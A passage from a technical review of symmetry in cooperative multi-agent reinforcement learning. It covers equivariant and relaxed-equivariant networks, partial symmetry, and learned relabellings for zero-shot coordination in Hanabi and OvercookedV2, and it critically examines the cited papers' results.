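Players who are exactly equivariant under this swap pull each lever half the time, so they earn about 0.50 on average. If both know that B pays more and choose it, they earn 1.01. The constraint lowers their average payoff by about half a point, even though the levers' payoffs differ by only a hundredth, because it stops them from using that difference to agree on a lever.

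Now suppose the players have to estimate the payoffs. Each independently collects 100 noisy samples of the payoff for matching on each lever, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average for one lever then has a standard error of 0.01, and the estimated gap between the levers has a standard error of about 0.014. A player who pulls the lever with the higher estimate picks B with probability

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{0.01}{0.014}\right) \approx 0.76$$

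where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two such players match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \approx 0.64$$

| Samples per lever | Player picks B | Players match |
|---|---|---|
| **25** | 64% | 54% |
| **100** | 76% | 64% |
| **400** | 92% | 86% |
| **1,600** | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The problem does not appear in self-play, because two players from the same training run learn from the same samples. They therefore always match and earn at least 1.

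With only these two levers, players who act on their estimates do no worse than matching half the time. If we add a third lever with a reward of 0.9 for a match, they can do worse than players who treat A and B as interchangeable. Even with 100 samples, players can clearly tell that the third lever's reward is lower than the other two. Players who treat A and B as interchangeable do best by always pulling the third lever, which earns 0.9. Players who follow their own estimates earn only about 0.64 with 100 samples, and need about 500 samples per lever to earn more than 0.9. Enforcing the symmetry therefore stops agents from using a real difference between A and B, but dropping it may lead them to act on a difference their partners can't reliably detect.

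### Small differences in value, large losses in coordination

Yu and colleagues prove that the best achievable values of a joint action and its relabelled version differ by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon + \gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

They take this as evidence that training with an approximate symmetry causes only a bounded error.

In the one-step lever game, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, so the bound is 0.01. This is correct, since "both pull A" and "both pull B" differ in value by exactly 0.01. But the equivariant pair loses about 0.51, because two separate players who each toss a coin will often pull different levers. The bound doesn't cover that loss because it treats the two players as one controller, who could toss a single coin and pull the same lever for both.

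### Putting the difference in the input

Swapping the levers' names is only an approximate symmetry because the payoffs are not swapped with them. If each player observes the payoffs, the designer can swap those too, which makes the symmetry exact over a pair of games, one in which A pays more and one in which B does. An equivariant network can then follow the rule "pull the lever that pays more" but not "pull B". Similarly, if robots sense the wind, the designer can rotate the observed wind direction along with the robots' positions.

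Particle physicists have similarly given an equivariant network for classifying particle collisions extra inputs that mark the collision axis, so that it could treat that direction differently. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) cite this example in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*.

This doesn't help players whose estimates are noisy, since each still observes different numbers. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) defines this as a separate problem, in which each agent sees its own noisy version of the game. All agents know how likely each game and each error is, but not which version their partner saw. The paper reduces this problem to ordinary zero-shot coordination. In the three-lever game, agents trained over many sets of noisy estimates could learn that the 0.9 lever is the better choice when samples are scarce.

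If the designer doesn't know what breaks the symmetry or can't measure it, the network itself has to allow deviations from exact equivariance.

### Networks that can depart from the symmetry

Finzi and colleagues split every weight matrix into two parts, $W = A + B$. The matrix $A$ must satisfy the equivariance constraint and $B$ can be anything. Training penalises both, but $B$ much more heavily:

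$$\frac{\|A\|^2}{2\sigma_A^2} + \frac{\|B\|^2}{2\sigma_B^2}, \qquad \sigma_B < \sigma_A$$

This is called a residual pathway prior, because $B$ only has to supply the remainder that $A$ can't fit. *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) gives the same split and penalty for each layer's bias terms.

For the five-colour Hanabi layer under all 120 permutations, $A$ has two free weights and $B$ has 25. If a network responds more strongly to blue than to red, the difference must be stored in $B$. The network can still represent everything an ordinary network can. In their experiments on moving objects, Finzi and colleagues used $\sigma_A^2 = 100{,}000$ and $\sigma_B^2 = 1$, so a weight in $B$ was penalised 100,000 times as much as an equally large one in $A$.

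Finzi and colleagues tested the split network on a double pendulum. Without wind, it predicted the pendulum's motion about as well as an exactly equivariant network. With wind, which breaks the rotational symmetry, it did better than both the equivariant network and an ordinary one. When they deliberately built in a wrong symmetry, the split network matched the ordinary network, while the equivariant one failed.

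They also trained single simulated robots to move. The split network usually learned faster than an ordinary one but made training unstable for the humanoid robot. Their curves show the best average reward reached so far, so a later decline would not appear in them.

Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, relax the sharing of weights instead. In the Hanabi layer under $C_5$, the weight from colour $j$ to colour $i$ depends only on the number of steps between them on the colour circle. The relaxed version mixes several such sets of weights, $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_L$, in proportions that depend on the particular colour $j$:

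$$W_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l(j)\,\Psi_l(\text{steps from } i \text{ to } j)$$

If each $w_l$ is the same for all five colours, the layer is exactly equivariant. A penalty on the differences between $w_l(\text{red})$, $w_l(\text{blue})$ and so on keeps the layer close to equivariant. With 64 inputs and 64 outputs per colour, an exactly equivariant layer has 20,480 weights, a relaxed layer with $L = 3$ has 61,455, and an unconstrained layer has 102,400.

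Wang and colleagues prove that if a function is only approximately symmetric, any exactly equivariant model of it must somewhere have an error of at least half the amount by which the function breaks the symmetry. If two levers have payoffs of 1 and 1.01, for example, an equivariant model must give them the same value. The best such value is 1.005, which is off by 0.005 for each lever.

A network with relaxed layers predicted later time steps of simulated smoke with imperfect rotational symmetry with an error of 0.80, compared with 1.05 for an exactly equivariant network and 1.21 for an ordinary one. All three did about equally well on ocean currents.

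Exact equivariance can still be the better choice when a symmetry is imperfect. In small experiments on moving objects, Hongbo Wang gradually broke the rotational symmetry of the simulated world. At orientations absent from training, the equivariant model's error rose but stayed below that of an unconstrained model, even when more than half of the symmetry was gone. When a symmetry is exact, as in Hanabi, *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* describes it as an open question whether networks with relaxed equivariance have any lasting advantage.

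### Switching the constraint off locally

Sometimes a symmetry holds almost everywhere but fails badly in a few places. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that walks across a 15 × 15 grid towards a goal. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees rotates the best moves, except where an obstacle blocks the way. The agent observes only its own position and the goal's, so rotating its observation doesn't rotate the obstacles.

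Chang and colleagues compare the real task with a perfectly symmetric one, whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over all rotations. For each state and action, $\epsilon_R(s,a)$ is the difference in reward between the tasks, and $\epsilon_P(s,a)$ is the total-variation distance between their next-state distributions, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they never overlap. A single update of the action values is then wrong by at most

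$$\delta(s,a) = \epsilon_R(s,a) + 2\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P(s,a)$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. (This $\delta$ is not the one in Yu and colleagues' definition.) The error spreads, because the value of each state depends on the values of the states that follow it. After all updates, the optimal values of the two tasks differ by at most $\max \delta/(1-\gamma)$.

Their remedy is a gate $\lambda(s,a)$, which is 0 where the agent should use the symmetry and 1 where it shouldn't. The bound becomes

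$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\,(1-\lambda(s,a))\,\delta(s,a)$$

which is 0 if the gate is 1 wherever the symmetry fails.

The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, no value can exceed 100. But if an obstacle blocks a move that would succeed in the three rotated positions, $\epsilon_P$ is 3/4 and the ungated bound is almost 15,000. The bound helps explain why local errors spread, but not how much they matter in practice.

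The agent learns the gate as it trains:

1. Train two networks to predict what follows each action, one equivariant and one unconstrained.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree. An equivariant predictor can't learn that a move fails in only one of four rotated positions, so the disagreement is large there.
3. Label unusually large disagreements as broken symmetry, and train the gate to predict these labels.
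4. Take action values from an equivariant network where the gate is 0 and from an unconstrained one where it is 1.

For continuous actions, a second gate selects either an equivariant or an unconstrained policy. It depends only on the state and is trained to switch to the unconstrained policy if the symmetry fails for at least one available action.

In the grid, Chang and colleagues used up to 40 obstacles, 100,000 training steps and five random seeds. The exactly equivariant agent's performance fell quickly as they added obstacles, and networks that relaxed the symmetry everywhere did only slightly better than ordinary ones. The gated agent earned the highest returns with obstacles and matched the equivariant agent without them.

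The results on simulated robots were more mixed, although the caption to the learning curves states that the gated method consistently outperformed all the others. The experiments used eight seeds for three walking and swimming robots and five for two robot arms. The gated agent was clearly best on the four-legged Ant and on the arm that had to reach both a target position and a target orientation, where exact equivariance made training unstable or caused it to collapse. On the one-legged Hopper, the gated agent learned fastest, but an ordinary agent finished slightly higher. The exactly equivariant agent finished ahead on Swimmer, whose symmetry is nearly exact.

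The method needs extra networks and training time. The designer also needs a rough idea of how common the exceptions are in order to choose the disagreement threshold. If something breaks the symmetry everywhere, as gravity can, the gate mostly selects the ordinary network and the agent gains little.

### Teams with partial symmetry

Yu and colleagues bring approximate symmetry to teams. Their method runs a move in the original and in the relabelled environment and compares the results. The score $D$ is 1 if the two agree perfectly and can fall to 0. If $D$ is high enough, the method uses the symmetry in two ways. It adds relabelled copies of past experience to the training data, and it penalises the policy network for responding differently to a situation and its relabelled version. (A similar penalty can encourage symmetries that the program has learned itself, as in *Structuring Value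 Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026).) The strength of both fades during training:

$$\lambda_k = D\,e^{-\beta k}$$

where $k$ counts training iterations and $\beta$ sets the speed of the decay. The idea is to learn quickly from the symmetry at first and pick up the exceptions later.

Yu and colleagues tested the fading penalty with three predators chasing one prey, three agents moving to three landmarks, and eight robots crossing to the opposite side of a formation, using ten seeds for each method. Noise or uneven ground broke the symmetry. Teams with the fading penalty learned faster and got higher rewards than teams using the same algorithms without it. When the penalty stayed at a constant strength, the teams eventually did worse than ordinary ones as the noise increased. In a fourth task, catching poachers with drones, an exactly equivariant network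 did better than an ordinary one under perfect symmetry but worse under partial symmetry.

They also ran trained policies on real robots. The robots came within 5 centimetres of each other in 2.1% of recorded states with the fading penalty and 5.6% without it.

### How arbitrary conventions could return

These results concern prediction, or agents that trained alone or with their test partners. None of the four studies in the table reports cross-play.

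| | Agents | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| **Wang and colleagues** | None | Prediction error |
| **Finzi and colleagues** | One | Prediction error, learning speed and return |
| **Chang and colleagues** | One | Learning speed and return |
| **Yu and colleagues** | Several, trained together | Learning speed and return |

Success in prediction may not carry over to coordination. When a network predicts a pendulum, the unconstrained part can only learn asymmetries that are in the data, such as the effect of wind. In a cooperative game, the partner's behaviour is part of the data. If a partner happens to favour one lever, choosing that lever earns a reward more often, and the unconstrained part can learn this asymmetry.

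A calculation for two *equal* levers shows how this affects the fading penalty. Suppose both players use the same network and lean slightly towards lever A, with log-odds $d$ of pulling it. This raises their expected return by about $d^2/8$, because they match more often, while Yu and colleagues' penalty subtracts about $\lambda_k d^2/2$. Following the gradient therefore removes the lean when $\lambda_k$ is above 1/4 and turns it into a convention when $\lambda_k$ is below 1/4. When the symmetry is exact, $\lambda_k$ starts at 1 and falls below 1/4 after about $1.4/\beta$ iterations. After that, chance can decide which lever the team settles on.

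A constant penalty above the threshold prevents this, but it doesn't solve the problem with the unequal levers. It only shrinks each player's preference for the higher estimate. If the players act greedily after training, even a tiny preference determines their choice, and players from different runs again match about 64% of the time.

Chang and colleagues' gate could fail in another way if each agent in a team treated its partner as part of the environment. Suppose a Hanabi partner has started to play its leftmost card after a blue hint but not after a red one. The unconstrained predictor can learn this and the equivariant one can't, so their disagreement would indicate that the symmetry fails for these hints. The gate would remove the constraint where the agents are forming a private convention. Giving both predictors the actions of *all* players should avoid this, because they would then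 only have to learn the rules of the game.

A designer can also limit what the unconstrained part can distinguish. In a version of Hanabi where completing the red stack earns a small bonus, the 24 colour permutations that leave red in place are still exact symmetries. Finzi and colleagues note that their method can relax a large group to a smaller one, so both parts of the network could respect these 24 exactly, with a penalty only on treating red differently. The five-colour layer would then have five free weights instead of 25, which would let it single out red but not favour blue over green.

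This version of Hanabi would also make a good cross-play test. Researchers could vary the bonus and compare networks that respect all 120 colour permutations, only the 24 that are exact symmetries, or those 24 with an added penalty for treating red differently. Before pairing agents from different runs, they should relabel the colours in each policy with one of the 24 exact symmetries, because any other permutation would move the bonus to a different colour.

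## Can the symmetries be found when nobody supplies them?

The rules of Hanabi make it clear that its colours are interchangeable. In other games, the symmetries are hard to see because they are buried in a long table of payoffs or in a simulator's code. The designer of an equivariant network has to find them before building it, whereas high entropy regularisation doesn't require a list of symmetries.

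### Searching a table of payoffs

Suppose two players see the same graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, and each names a point without consulting the other. Both earn 2 if they name the same point, 1 if a line joins their two points, and nothing otherwise. A relabelling of the actions preserves these payoffs only if both players rename the points in the same way and joined points stay joined. Finding the game's symmetries therefore means finding the graph's symmetries, and nobody knows an algorithm that always does this quickly.

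In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a construction of this kind to prove that deciding whether a game has any symmetry besides the identity is as hard as deciding whether a graph has one. The game problem is also no harder, because a program can turn any payoff table into a graph with labelled lines. Finding relabellings that generate the whole symmetry group is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. Both results hold even for two players who share a reward. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008) had already related the search for symmetries in decision processes to graph isomorphism.

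Muglich and colleagues cite the 2008 paper when they write that discovering symmetries automatically can be computationally infeasible. The link to graph isomorphism alone doesn't establish this. As Tewolde and colleagues explain, most researchers expect graph isomorphism to be easier than the hardest problems in NP. The fastest known algorithm, by László Babai, takes longer than polynomial time in the size of the graph but far less than exponential time. These are also worst-case results, and many games are much easier. In the three-action table game from the first section, a program could try all 36 ways of permuting the two players' actions.

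Tewolde and colleagues identify several cases with fast algorithms, including finding a single player's duplicate actions and finding symmetries that exchange players but keep the numbering of their actions. If the number of actions per player is bounded, a program can find all the symmetries in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

The main obstacle in Hanabi is the size of that table. The deck alone has $50!/48^5$ distinguishable orders, more than $10^{56}$, so no program could even read a full description of the game. A short description may make a symmetry obvious, as Hanabi's rules do, but it can also make the search for symmetries hard again. Tewolde and colleagues show this for games described by a network of which players affect each other, even with two actions per player.

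Checking a proposed symmetry is much easier than finding one. If the game is given as a payoff table, a program only has to compare each payoff with its relabelled counterpart. If it is given as a simulator, the program can compare moves with their relabelled versions, as Yu and colleagues do. One mismatch in the rules disproves the symmetry, but agreement over many samples only makes it likely.

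An exact search also rejects approximate symmetries, such as the swap of two levers with rewards of 1 and 1.01. Tewolde and colleagues leave such symmetries to future work.

Knowing the symmetries doesn't make the best equivariant policy easy to find either. If the policy didn't have to be equivariant, a designer with a team's payoff table could simply pick the largest entry. The constraint means the designer has to adjust probabilities instead, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding even an equilibrium that respects given symmetries is, in general, as hard as the problems that gradient descent solves. That equilibrium may still be poor, like the one with a return of 1/9 in the ten-lever game, because equilibrium only means that no player gains by changing strategy alone.

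### Relabellings that preserve good policies

Muglich and colleagues look for symmetries in agents' behaviour instead of in the game's rules. A relabelling counts as an expected return symmetry if it turns the best self-play policies into other best self-play policies, even if it changes the game.

The exact definition starts with policies that explore. For a fixed temperature $\alpha > 0$, it considers joint policies in which each agent's action probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q^i(a \mid \tau)/\alpha}$, as they are where entropy-regularised training comes to rest. Let $\Pi^\alpha_*$ be the set of these policies with the highest self-play return, and let $\Psi$ contain every one-to-one relabelling of states, actions and observations. The expected return symmetries are then

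$$\Phi^{ER} = \{\phi \in \Psi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi^\alpha_* \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi^\alpha_*\}$$

These relabellings form a group, because applying two in turn still gives a best policy and, since there are finitely many, repeating any one enough times undoes it. The group contains all the game symmetries, because a game symmetry changes neither a policy's return nor its action values.

Other-play can use this larger group in place of the game's symmetry group. The agent then has to cooperate with more kinds of partner, which helps only if it might meet such partners. Muglich and colleagues point out that other-play is just self-play when the group contains only the identity. If the group instead contains every one-to-one map between policies, most partners play badly and the agent learns to respond to random play. Expected return symmetries are meant to supply varied partners that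 all play well.

### Why the policies have to explore

The ICLR 2025 version of the paper explains this with a variant of the cat and dog game. Alice's signal is now a light, and turning it on earns 0.01 points. Revealing the pet loses 5 points, a correct guess of "dog" earns 11 instead of 10, and Bob gets only half a point for bailing out.

Because the rewards are unequal, this game's only symmetry is the identity, so other-play with game symmetries has no effect. Yet two codes, "on means dog" and "on means cat", still earn 10.505 each on average. Swapping "on" and "off" turns one code into the other. If other-play includes this swap, the light carries no information on average, and the best policy is to reveal the pet and earn 5.5.

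Suppose the agents explored by occasionally taking an action completely at random. If Alice normally used the light, she would reveal the pet and bail out equally rarely, so exchanging those two actions wouldn't change her return. The definition would count the exchange as a symmetry, and other-play would discourage her from treating the two actions differently. Under the exponential rule, she reveals more often than she bails out because revealing is worth more, so the exchange lowers her return and the definition excludes it.

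Under the exact definition, the swap in this example is only an approximate symmetry. After the swap, Alice turns the light on as often as she used to leave it off, but turning it on earns an extra 0.01, so her action probabilities no longer match her action values. At the experiment's temperature of 0.375, the odds between the two signals are wrong by about 5%.

A revised preprint replaces the cat and dog with a game in which the symmetry is exact. Two players each pick action 0 or 1. If both pick 0, they earn 1 immediately. If both pick 1, they move to a different state and earn 1 a step later. If their choices differ, they earn nothing. Without discounting, swapping the actions leaves the value of every first choice unchanged, but it isn't a symmetry of the game because it changes which state the players move to.

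If $x$ is the probability of picking 0, the exploring policies satisfy

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2x-1)/\alpha}}$$

For any temperature below 1/2, this has two solutions that favour an action, one for each convention, and the swap turns each convention into the other. At a temperature of 0.25, the players pick 0 either 98% or 2% of the time. Two players earn 0.96 if they share a convention and 0.04 if they don't.

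In this game, equivariance under expected return symmetries also rules out a better strategy. It requires a player to treat the two actions alike and so toss a coin, which earns 1/2 on average. Two designers who read the rules could instead agree to take the immediate reward and always earn 1. Equivariance under the game's own symmetries permits that choice.

The exact definition is also fragile. A discount factor of 0.99 makes the immediate reward slightly better, so only one convention is optimal and the swap is no longer in the group. Separate self-play runs could still end in either convention, so a useful search has to accept relabellings that approximately preserve the return.

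Muglich and colleagues recovered the swap in the revised game, but only after adding a small bias against the identity, because both relabellings preserve the return equally well. This barely tested discovery, since there were only two candidates and the bias was against one of them. The three-lever game gives slightly stronger evidence. Five agents each trained 20 policies, searched all permutations of the actions and observations, and kept the six relabellings with the highest return. All five found exactly the six game symmetries, although the designers had set the number to keep in advance.

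### How a program learns a relabelling

Hanabi has far too many observations for a search through all permutations. Muglich and colleagues search over the actions and let a neural network learn the matching change to the observations:

1. Train six self-play teams with different random seeds, then freeze their weights.
2. Pick two of the 20 actions and swap them for both players.
3. Put a small network in front of the frozen agents. It receives each observation and passes on an altered one. The frozen agent chooses an action, and the program applies the swap before carrying it out.
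4. Train only this observation network, by reinforcement learning, to make the altered teams score as highly as possible.
5. Repeat this for 64 randomly chosen swaps and keep the 11 with the highest average score.

If the swap exchanges "hint red" and "hint blue", the network can restore the score by exchanging red and blue in everything the agent sees. This exchange is a colour symmetry, and the network can find it without a built-in concept of colour.

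Only ten of the 190 possible swaps of two actions exchange two colour hints. A random sample of 64 swaps contains about 3.4 of these on average, so most of the 11 relabellings that survive are probably unrelated to colour symmetry. They may, for instance, exchange two card positions or two kinds of hint.

This first round does not force the observation network to learn a relabelling. The network is trained like any other agent, except that it acts through a frozen agent. It could learn to send whatever input makes the frozen agent choose a good action, and so merge observations that a true relabelling would keep separate. The same network has to work with six different frozen agents, which limits how far it can do this.

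A second round adds two terms that push the maps towards forming a group. It draws another 64 swaps and trains each new map $\phi$ to maximise the average of

$$(1-\lambda_1)\,J(\phi(\pi)) + \lambda_1\,J(\phi_i\,\phi\,\phi_j(\pi)) - \lambda_2\,d(o, \phi(\phi(o)))^2$$

Here $\pi$ is one of the frozen teams, $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are random maps from the first round, and $d$ measures the distance between two observations. The second term rewards maps that still preserve the return when combined with others. The third penalises a map if applying it twice doesn't give back the original observation $o$, as a swap should. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were 0.65 and $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. The program again keeps the best 11 maps, and other-play uses them to train new agents.

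The method works without access to the rules, but it requires a lot of play. Each map in the second round took 2.25 billion time steps, so 64 maps took 144 billion. Each of the five designers in the Hanabi experiment had to learn their own maps. Muglich and colleagues report that the search is very sensitive to its starting point, and they initialized each layer of the observation network as an identity matrix.

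### The learned maps are not a group

Muglich and colleagues tested the maps on six Hanabi teams that were not used to train the maps. Without the maps, the teams scored 24.04. If the maps were exact and formed a group, applying one, two or three of them in a row would leave that score unchanged.

| | Score after one map | After two | After three | Error after applying a map twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
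| **First round** | 22.88 | 21.10 | 20.36 | 31.4% |
| **Second round** | 23.32 | 22.16 | 20.94 | 16.7% |

The last column gives the distance between the original and recovered history as a share of the original's size. Muglich and colleagues conclude that the maps approximately form a group. The second round clearly helped, but applying three maps in a row still lowered the score by more than three points, and an error of 16.7% is large for something that should be a swap of labels.

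The symmetrizer's proof requires the relabellings to form a group. Muglich and colleagues write that averaging a policy over its relabelled versions makes it unchanged by every relabelling in the group. This is true for an exact group, but it isn't guaranteed for 11 separately learned maps. The designers also learn different maps, so even a perfect average over one designer's set could leave a convention that clashes with another designer's.

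### Results in Hanabi

Muglich and colleagues compared three pools of five agents, all trained with independent PPO. The first pool used self-play, the second other-play with all 120 colour permutations, and the third other-play with learned maps. Each designer trained five policies and entered the one with the highest return. The scores are the same in the conference version and the revised preprint.

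| | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play | Median with colour symmetrizer | Median with learned symmetrizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain PPO** | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| **Other-play, 120 colour permutations** | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 | 8.70 | 9.91 |
| **Other-play, 11 learned maps** | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 | 22.50 | 22.25 |

The learned maps raised mean cross-play by 13 points over the colour permutations while lowering self-play by only 0.07. Colour symmetry alone can't explain this, since the pool trained with colour permutations already had all of it. The result fits the suspicion that many clashes in Hanabi come from conventions that treat the colours alike, such as which card a rank hint refers to. Charts of the best agent from each pool also fit this suspicion. Both agents tended to play their fifth card after a rank hint, but the agent trained with learned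 maps did so more consistently.

Symmetrizing had much smaller effects. The colour symmetrizer raised the medians of all three pools, by 0.02, 0.56 and 0.47 points, though the 0.02 gain is within the standard error of 0.03. The learned symmetrizer slightly lowered the median for self-play agents, and it did better than the colour symmetrizer for agents trained on colour permutations. These results, from Muglich and colleagues' own table, don't support their statement that both symmetrizers improve every pool, with the learned one working better for self-play agents and the colour one for the other two.

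The errors reported in the table don't show how reliable the means are. Plain PPO's mean is 3.9 points above its median, and a mean and a median never differ by more than one standard deviation. If the median is taken over pairs of agents, as seems likely, the standard deviation across pairs is at least 3.9, so the mean of even 20 independent pairs would have a standard error of at least 0.87. The table gives 0.17, which probably reflects variation between games rather than between agents. The 13-point lead is still too large to dismiss, though it comes from five agents per pool.

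Some incompatibility also remains. Agents trained with learned maps averaged 23.59 with partners relabelled by those maps, but only 21.64 with agents from other designers. The two-point difference must come from conventions that the maps don't connect, or from differences between the designers' maps.

### OvercookedV2

In the cooking game OvercookedV2, Muglich and colleagues learned the maps another way. They took two self-play teams at a time and trained a map that relabels a player from one team so that it works well with a player from the other. The program also learns how to change the actions, so researchers don't have to choose an action swap in advance. But the method assumes that some of the teams are relabelled versions of each other. If they aren't, a flexible map may learn to turn one player into a better partner instead.

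On one of the game's simpler layouts, each of five designers trained 12 teams, learned 16 maps from those teams and used the maps in other-play.

| | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain PPO** | 162.33 | 6.74 |
| **Other-play with learned maps** | 27.81 | 15.8 |

Cross-play more than doubled, and Muglich and colleagues stress that the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank. It shrank from about 156 points to 12, but nearly all of that came from the fall in self-play. With their training partners, the new agents cook far less than the old ones did. One would expect this if many of the learned maps turned good partners into poor ones, so that the agents had to prepare for partners who couldn't help them. The new cross-play score of 15.8 is also low. Benintendi and colleagues later measured 104.2 in cross-play for ordinary PPO in OvercookedV2, though they changed the input images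 and may have used a different layout.

### A weak baseline and a narrow pool

The plain PPO agents in the Hanabi experiment coordinated unusually badly. Forkel and colleagues measured 15.45 in cross-play for the same algorithm with little entropy regularisation, and 24.45 after they raised the entropy coefficient to 0.05. The higher score, achieved without any maps, is almost three points above that of the agents with learned maps. Part of the difference between the plain PPO results may come from the networks. Forkel and colleagues found that agents without memory need a much higher coefficient than agents with an LSTM before agents from separate runs become compatible. They suggest that an agent that sees only the latest observation has to rely on very specialised conventions to communicate.

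The experiment therefore shows that learned maps can help badly matched agents coordinate, but not that they add anything to well-tuned training. Yokai would be a better test than two-player Hanabi, as it would be for equivariant networks, because high entropy alone doesn't solve Yokai.

Muglich and colleagues warn that their method depends heavily on the policies used to learn the maps. If no agent in the pool uses a piece of information, a map can scramble it without lowering anyone's score. Other-play would then teach new agents to ignore information that might have helped them. Testing the maps on unseen teams guards against this only if those teams play differently from the ones in the pool, and in Hanabi both groups came from the same training method. Forkel and colleagues add that the search may miss some of the game's real symmetries. Muglich and colleagues also acknowledge that no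 relabelling of actions and observations can connect the "repeat" and "switch" rules of the two-lever game.

### From learned maps to an equivariant network

Other researchers have searched for symmetries in decision problems, mostly to make the problems smaller. Tewolde and colleagues describe a 2007 algorithm by Gilpin and Sandholm that detects and merges equivalent parts of a large game before solving it. Muglich and colleagues cite Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2022), who learn a simplified version of a single agent's task. These methods can help an agent find a good policy, but they weren't designed to make separately trained agents compatible.

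A designer who wants an equivariant network could use the learned maps as guesses at the symmetries. If a map comes close to reordering the entries of an observation, a program can round it to that exact reordering and check it in the simulator. The program can then combine the maps that pass until no new ones appear, which gives a group. In Hanabi, four colour swaps, such as those that exchange red with each of the other colours, are enough to generate all 120 colour permutations. A random draw of 64 of the 190 possible action swaps would often include too few colour swaps to do this, but trying all 190 would include all ten.

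The check would also reject every return symmetry that isn't a game symmetry, and those probably raised cross-play far above the 8.61 achieved with colour permutations. To keep them, a designer would have to use inexact maps in other-play, as Muglich and colleagues did, and give up the guarantee that makes an equivariant network attractive.
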